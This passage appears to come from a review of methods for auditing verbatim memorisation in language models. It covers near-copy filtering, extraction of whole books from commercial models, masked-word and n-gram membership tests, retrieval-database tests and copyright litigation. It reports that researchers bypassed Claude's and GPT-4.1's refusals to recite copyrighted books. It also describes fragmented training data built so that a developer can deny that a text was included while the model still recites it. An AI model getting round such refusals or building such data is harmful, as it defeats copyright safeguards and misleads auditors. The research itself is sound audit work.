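Near-copies are also central to a disagreement over whether a model can recite text that was not in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tests this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models the first 25 tokens of each training document and collected every case in which a model produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They then deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they appeared in the data and trained new models from scratch.

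The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also deleted passages that shared shorter sequences with the targets, the figure fell to about 1%.

The original researchers largely agree with Cooper and colleagues' objection that the exact filter left near-copies in the data. They attribute the surviving completions to near-copies, shorter overlapping fragments and text that is easy to predict, such as counting. But they conclude that defining membership by shared sequences is inadequate, whereas Cooper and colleagues count near-copies as members.

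The fall from 40% to 1% is evidence that the models had learned from similar text. It doesn't prove that they had memorised near-copies, because the stricter filter may also have deleted the examples a model could learn a pattern from. For example, deleting one run of dates leaves other runs in the data, but deleting everything that overlaps with it may remove most of the others.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes preparations for repeating the experiment on a small OLMo 2 model. Many of the documents the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions. The 40% may therefore not apply to a news article that appeared on only one site.

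The original study also showed that someone could exploit the definition deliberately. Models were fine-tuned on specially built data, including overlapping fragments of a target text that were each too short to count as a match. They learned to complete the target, although it did not count as a member of the data. Building such data requires having the full text, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. But a developer could truthfully say that no long sequence from an article was in the training data, even though the model can recite the article.

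Exact searches can also miss text that is in the collection being searched. Liu and colleagues took the 50 longest runs that their models had reproduced from each book and searched for them in two large public collections of web text. An exact search missed about 90% of the runs longer than 150 words, while a search that ignored capital letters and punctuation missed only about 13%. A researcher who used the exact search to choose non-members would have mislabelled most of these runs.

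That result also weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that the missing passages show the models trained on complete pirated books rather than on excerpts posted online. Most of the longest runs were on the open web in nearly identical form, so the models could have learned them there. Liu and colleagues do have other evidence for training on pirated books, since 80 of the 81 books are in known pirated collections.

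### Controls for each error

An auditor can test for reworded recitation by scoring how close an output is to the article and to other reports of the same event. If the model has learned only the facts, its output should be about equally close to each. If its output is consistently closer to the article and repeats choices that the facts don't require, such as mentioning the dogs before the piano, the model probably learned the article's wording. An output can also be closer to an article because that article's wording is more predictable, so the auditor should run the same comparison on events after the model's training cutoff, with no documents supplied.

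To measure leakage, the auditor can give the model the same kind of paraphrase for passages it can't have seen. The same writer or model should produce all the paraphrases, to the same instructions and length. Suppose coverage in five-word runs is 46% for old books and 38% for new ones. Then most of the 46% comes from common phrases and leakage, and memory explains only about eight points. If runs of at least 40 words cover 6% of the old books and none of the new ones, that is better evidence of memory, even though the percentage is smaller.

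When new books in the right style are not available, a partial substitute is to paraphrase an old passage and write a summary that fits the original and the paraphrase equally well. A model with no memory of the passage should match the summary to each version about equally often, unless the original is phrased more naturally. Testing the model on pairs made from new passages would show how much natural phrasing affects its choice.

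Near-copies require a different check, because the model has memorised something. The auditor can look for wording that differs between the versions in circulation. If the model writes "port" and "travellers", it probably learned the sentence from the blog. If it writes "harbour" and "passengers", it may have learned the newspaper's own text or an exact copy elsewhere.

The auditor can extend the synonym test by replacing the whole article in the prompt with a close paraphrase. If the model then writes a ten-word sequence that appears in the original article but not in the paraphrase, it must have remembered the sequence or arrived at it by rewording the paraphrase.

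A model given a paraphrase may restore some of the original wording without having memorised the article. The auditor can measure how often this happens by testing articles published after the training cutoff. Suppose the model restores ten consecutive original words in 24 of 200 older articles and in 10 of 199 new ones. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so memory probably affects some of the outputs. But about 10 of the 24 matches would be expected without memory, and the test can't identify which ones. A longer match would be stronger evidence of memory for an individual article. Even then, the result would apply only to the output produced from the paraphrase, not to one produced from the original article.

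## Tests of deployed systems

The clearest evidence of memorisation in a model's output is a long verbatim passage that was not in the prompt. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for such passages in the output of four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They sent requests through the developers' APIs and saw only the generated text.

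### Whole books from an opening sentence

The researchers tried 13 books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, and used a 14th as a control. They treated each book as follows:

1. Take the first sentence or two, give the model the beginning, and ask it to continue the text word for word.
2. Go on only if the reply contains a run of words covering at least 60% of the part held back.
3. Keep asking the model to continue until it refuses, signals the end of the book or reaches a limit on requests.
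4. Join the replies and compare them with the book.

Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers bypassed their refusals. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with the cost of the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
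|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most runs on copyrighted books yielded 10% or less, but even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced came to about 3,700 words.

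The table doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly report the single best run. GPT-4.1's figure is particularly uninformative because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers extracted more text when they restarted it at each chapter's first sentence and retried after refusals.

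Their matching rule is much stricter than the one based on five-word runs in the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* dispute. A program finds the longest run of words that the output and the book share, then searches the text on either side of it in the same way. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words left, not counting words in the gaps, divided by the length of the book.

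This rule excludes text that only resembles the book. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* scored zero even though it had the right characters in the right scene and included a pale shape among the trees.

The researchers provided only the book's opening words, so the prompt can't have supplied the matching passages. Each later request included the conversation so far. The model's earlier output could cue the next passage but didn't contain it, unless the book repeats itself. The model could also have copied that output, but this wouldn't raise the score because the program counts each part of the book only once.

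The control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel released on 31 July 2025, long after the models were trained. All four models failed at the first step. A single control that never reached the later steps can't establish a false-positive rate, but chance is very unlikely to explain thousands of consecutive words. A hidden web search is a more plausible alternative. The control is slight evidence against it, because the novel was on sale when the tests began in mid-August and a search might have found its opening.

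### Filling in hard-to-guess words

Extraction at this length works only for text that a model has memorised very well and is willing to recite. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, ask for one word at a time instead:

1. Use a small language model to find words in the passage that are hard to predict from the text around them.
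2. Optionally, discard any word that other small models can guess.
3. Hide one of the remaining words, show the tested model the rest of the passage, and ask for the missing word.
4. Repeat for the other words, and flag the passage as memorised if the model recovers at least two.

In the sentence about the ferry, "piano" would be a good word to hide, because a model that had never seen the article would be more likely to guess "suitcase" or "goat".

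The researchers tested GPT-4 on BookMIA, the set of excerpts from famous books and from books published in 2023. The test flagged 63.9% of the excerpts from famous books, and 82.6% of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 13% of the excerpts from the 2023 books. A test based on GPT-4's continuations of the excerpts flagged about as many from famous books, but also roughly 48% of those from the 2023 books.

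The researchers also tried the test on the 100 articles that *The New York Times* had listed in its lawsuit as memorised by GPT-4, using 100 CNN articles published after the model's cutoff as negative examples. The reported rates imply that the test flagged 44 of the Times articles and 24 of the CNN articles. Discarding words that small models could guess reduced these counts to 14 and 6, which removed most of the correct flags as well as most of the false ones.

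In this test, the model sees everything except one word, so the visible text can supply the answer. The word may appear elsewhere in the passage, or only a few words may fit the gap. Ravichander and colleagues cite GPT-4's recovery of "photosynthesis" in the question "Which of these is produced during [MASK]?" as slight evidence that the model had seen a science benchmark. But a student who had never seen the question might well guess the same word.

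Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 recovered 17.0% of the hard words in a set of expert science questions that it had probably never seen. The filter lowered this to 6.6%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on those questions, it recovered 89.5% without the filter and 84.8% with it. The test therefore detects strong memorisation easily, but fine-tuning on a small set may produce much stronger memorisation than ordinary training does.

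A model can also fill the gap from general knowledge. It can learn the name of a character in a famous novel from reviews and summaries, without memorising the page where the name appears. The 2023 books had no such coverage when the model was trained, so BookMIA can't separate knowing about a book from knowing its wording. An auditor could partly correct for this by hiding unusual adjectives and verbs, which a review is less likely to repeat.

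Restricting the auditor to text also makes detection less accurate. On Llama 2 70B, when the masked-word test caught 8.5% of the famous excerpts, 64.9% of its flags were correct. A test that used token probabilities caught 10.0%, and 99.5% of its flags were correct, though the difference in dates may have helped it.

### Sampling continuations

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* presents a test that asks for longer continuations but doesn't require the model to get them entirely right:

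1. Give the model the first half of a text and ask it to write the rest.
2. Collect 50 or 100 different continuations.
3. For each one, calculate the share of words in the true second half that fall within runs it has in common with the continuation. Count only runs above a minimum length.
4. Combine the scores, for example by keeping the highest.
5. Classify the text as a member if the result exceeds a threshold.

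If the true second half has 200 words and the best of 50 continuations shares runs covering 30 of them, the score is 15%. Taking the highest score helps find text that the model recites only occasionally, but it also gives the model 50 chances to match the text through ordinary prediction, so any controls need 50 continuations too.

The researchers used two sets of Wikipedia text. The first contains pages from before 2017 and different pages written after 1 March 2024. The second contains two versions of each page, one from 2016 and one from 2024 or later. The table gives the AUC for each set.

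| Model | Different pages | Versions of the same page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The high scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are probably due in large part to differences in date, as scores on WikiMIA are. Comparing versions of the same page reduces this problem but creates another. A page from 2024 contains many sentences that editors wrote between 2017 and 2023, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o have cutoffs in late 2023, so they may have trained on most of the supposedly unseen version. The researchers conclude that newer models are more resistant to the test, but the low scores could also come from labels that are less accurate for newer models. GPT-3.5, with a cutoff in August 2021, would have seen less of the later text.

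A model can also guess part of the hidden half of a text from the visible half, because names, titles and set phrases recur. The book summaries leak information in the same way, and matched controls can measure this leakage. A score well above that of the controls suggests that the model learned something about the text in training, but not necessarily that it memorised a particular passage.

### What the auditor cannot see

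The masked-word and continuation tests depend on the auditor knowing what the model was given. In a commercial product, the user's message may be only part of the input, and the developer may alter or block the output before the user sees it. Each of the following can make recitation look like use of the supplied text, or the reverse.

| Hidden factor | How copying can look like memory | How memory can stay hidden |
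|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The operator has pasted the article into them. | They tell the model to paraphrase and never quote. |
| Web search | A search finds the article in a run that should have no document. | The model summarises the search results instead of reciting. |
| Retrieved documents | The operator's collection contains the article. | An irrelevant document suppresses recall. |
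| Stored user memory | The system has saved text from an earlier conversation. | A saved preference asks for short answers. |
| Output filters | A filter blocks copies of new articles but not old ones, so members come out more often than controls. | A filter blocks the recited passage. |
| Silent model changes | After the auditor tests the members, the developer switches to a model that copies less, and the auditor tests the controls on that one. | The new version refuses a request that the old one answered. |

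Web search is especially hard to test from outputs because the system may read much more than it shows. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Browse, ChatGPT's web-search feature, turns the user's question into a search query, selects pages, and extracts relevant passages for the model. Users see the answer and its links but not those passages. OpenAI also says the model limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer. A short quotation may therefore reflect that limit rather than how much text the model had.

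Filters can hide even strong memorisation. During the book experiments, Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to documentation about its safeguard against reciting copyrighted text. An auditor would be wrong to record that reply as a failure to recall. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 could refuse a request and later answer an identical one.

Developers also change or withdraw models. When Ravichander and colleagues tried the articles from the Times lawsuit in May 2024, the GPT models no longer reproduced them exactly. The researchers suspect further training or output filters. Further training might have weakened the models' memory of the articles or only taught the models not to recite, while a filter would have left the memory intact. A tester who sees only the output text can't tell which of these happened.

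An auditor can detect some hidden sources by testing the system on articles published after the model's training cutoff. If the system reproduces 60 words from last week's newspaper without being given the article, it must have found them somewhere other than memory, unless they are an old quotation. A system that fails this test may still have a hidden source, because it may be able to find a famous article from 2015 but not last week's.

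Testers can remove several of these problems by using a programming interface with search and other tools switched off, or a new account with no stored memory. Sending the members and controls in random order prevents a model update from affecting mainly one group. But results from the interface apply only to the model under those settings, so they don't show where ChatGPT got a passage in an earlier conversation with search switched on.

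### Testing a retrieval database

*S-RAG* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets an auditor test whether a system's hidden retrieval database contains a given text. The auditor asks the system to complete the first half of the text. If the database contains the text, the system will probably retrieve it, which makes the remaining words easy for the model to predict.

The auditor first builds an imitation of the target system and puts some texts in its database while leaving others out. The auditor then uses a small language model to find the quarter of the words in each text's second half that are hardest to predict. For each of those words, the auditor gives the imitation system the text before it and records the probability the system assigns to that word.

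The auditor then counts how many of these probabilities fall between 0 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, and trains a classifier to predict from the counts whether a text is in the database. The auditor then collects the same counts from the real system and gives them to the classifier.

Zeng and colleagues compared S-RAG with simpler tests on a set of patient-doctor conversations. The table gives AUCs for a system using Llama 3 8B, including results under two defences. In one, the operator instructs the model not to repeat retrieved text or reveal whether a text is present. In the other, the system rewords each query before searching.

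| Test | No defence | Protective instructions | Reworded queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the system whether it has the text | 0.743 | 0.498 | 0.496 |
| Hide words and count correct guesses | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.787 |
| S-RAG | 0.983 | 0.946 | 0.919 |

S-RAG was less accurate on travel posts from Reddit, where its AUC was 0.942 without a defence and 0.796 when queries were reworded as a defence. With GPT-4o mini, the estimated cost was about two cents per text.

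S-RAG needs token probabilities, despite its "black-box" label, so an auditor with text-only access can't use it. The test that hides words needs only text and did nearly as well as S-RAG when the system had no defence.

Both tests can mistake memory for retrieval. If the model has memorised a news article, it will assign high probabilities to the hard words even when the article isn't in the database. Zeng and colleagues say that their method separates the two influences, but it includes no comparison with retrieval switched off. The models had probably not memorised many of the patient conversations, so the experiments hardly tested that claim. An auditor could run the same check on the model without its retrieval system and compare the results, if the operator or developer allows it. Even a correct result would show only that the document was in the database, not that the system used it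 for a particular answer.

### Disputes in court

In the lawsuit by *The New York Times*, the two sides disagreed about how much of an article a prompt had to contain before the model would reproduce the rest. In its motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI (2024) argued that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce its 100 examples, and had to "feed the tool portions of the very articles" it wanted reproduced. The Times replied that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

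These accounts are compatible, since the opening sentences are a portion of an article. The main inference holds under both, because text in the prompt explains why the output repeats that text, but not why the model continues with paragraphs it wasn't given. A longer excerpt or a large number of attempts does weaken the claim that an ordinary user would see the passage. OpenAI added that virtually all the passages were on several public websites. The model may therefore have learned them from copies, which still counts as memorisation.

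Lemley and Cooper note that in 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claim that the models' outputs were substantially similar to the newspaper's articles. The court did not decide where any passage came from.

#### Counting copies in real conversations

By September 2026, OpenAI and the publishers had both searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reports that its expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles, a rate of 0.00012%, and that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words long.

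The rate is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with news. When OpenAI objected earlier to handing over the conversations, it said in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% were unrelated to their claims about outputs. That leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. If all 24 copies were among them, the rate in that group was at least 1.2%.

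Neither rate measures memorisation. Most users never ask for an article's text, and safeguards may stop the model from reciting it to those who do. Some of the 24 copies may not have come from memory, because a user could have pasted in the article or Browse could have retrieved it. To determine each copy's source, an expert would need the conversation's full input, including retrieved passages that the user never saw.

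The experts also prompted the models directly. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in any of the more than 68,000 outputs. He then used techniques designed to force recitation on 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. Experts for three of the publishers sent over 250 million prompts, some to models and settings unavailable in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and an average of under 4.4% of each one's text.

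OpenAI uses these results to argue that copying is rare, and the results support that for ordinary use. They also suggest that the models memorised parts of some articles, if the matches are longer than ordinary prediction would produce. A small percentage could still be a large number of articles, because the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

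The publishers have also sought access to better evidence of what was in OpenAI's training data. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they allege that OpenAI misrepresented its ability to search that data.

#### Retrieved news articles

In the same litigation, The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the models contain copies of its articles and can recite them. It separately alleges that the defendants use Microsoft's Bing search index to retrieve articles and generate answers with verbatim excerpts and detailed summaries. The same excerpt could therefore support different claims depending on whether it came from memory or from a search.

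OpenAI also treats the two kinds of copying separately. It argues that Browse extracts facts, which nobody owns, and that this is fair use, an exception to US copyright. It adds that publishers implicitly permitted the copying if they knew how to block its crawler and didn't. It says that in over 96% of the alleged instances, it received only a short snippet in a list of search results and never requested the page.

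PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers reject both defences. They argue that using articles to answer questions serves the same purpose as the articles, which is to deliver news. They also say they objected through terms of use and blocking, and that copyright holders don't have to opt out.

OpenAI in turn accuses the publishers of confusing training with web browsing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT can discuss current news because it can browse the web. This is reasonable for articles published after a model's training cutoff. For older articles, the text could come from either training or browsing, so the auditor needs to know whether a search ran. Rijo reported on 2 November 2026 that the parties were still waiting for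 a ruling.

#### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German music-rights society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Lemley and Cooper recount that on 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that reproducing the lyrics in outputs infringed copyright and that the model itself contained a copy of them. OpenAI appealed, and Ahmed and colleagues described the appeal as pending in January 2026.

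Ahmed and colleagues cite the case as an example of extraction with simple prompts. A request for a song's lyrics doesn't contain the lyrics, so it avoids the argument over excerpts in the Times case. But lyrics are easy to find online, so a test of this kind still has to exclude web search.

Other courts need not follow the Munich ruling. In a 2025 case between Getty Images and Stability AI, an English court held that an image-generation model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Lemley and Cooper write that US courts have not yet considered the question.

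### Records that make an audit repeatable

The argument over the Times examples would have been narrower if both sides had started from a complete log of the prompts and attempts. An auditor should keep:

- the exact input for every request, including earlier turns, attached files and any instructions the auditor set;
- the product or interface, the model's full version name, and the settings for search, retrieval, stored memory, randomness and maximum length;
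- the date and time of each request;
- the number of requests for each text, including refusals, empty replies, errors and abandoned attempts;
- the controls, how the auditor chose them, and their results under the same settings;
- the complete outputs, the matching rule and the threshold, with a note of when the auditor fixed them.

Auditors who report only their best run should say how many others they tried, because one success in 20 runs and one in 20,000 support different claims about how easily the model reproduces a passage. Auditors should also count empty replies separately, since a filter may have removed the passage they were testing for.

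These records are needed even when the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero. Ahmed and colleagues used that setting for all four models and still saw refusals change over time. They recorded version names and limited the experiments to one month because the systems were likely to change. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app. Once a developer withdraws a model entirely, nobody outside the company can repeat the requests, but other researchers can still check saved outputs against the book and the controls.
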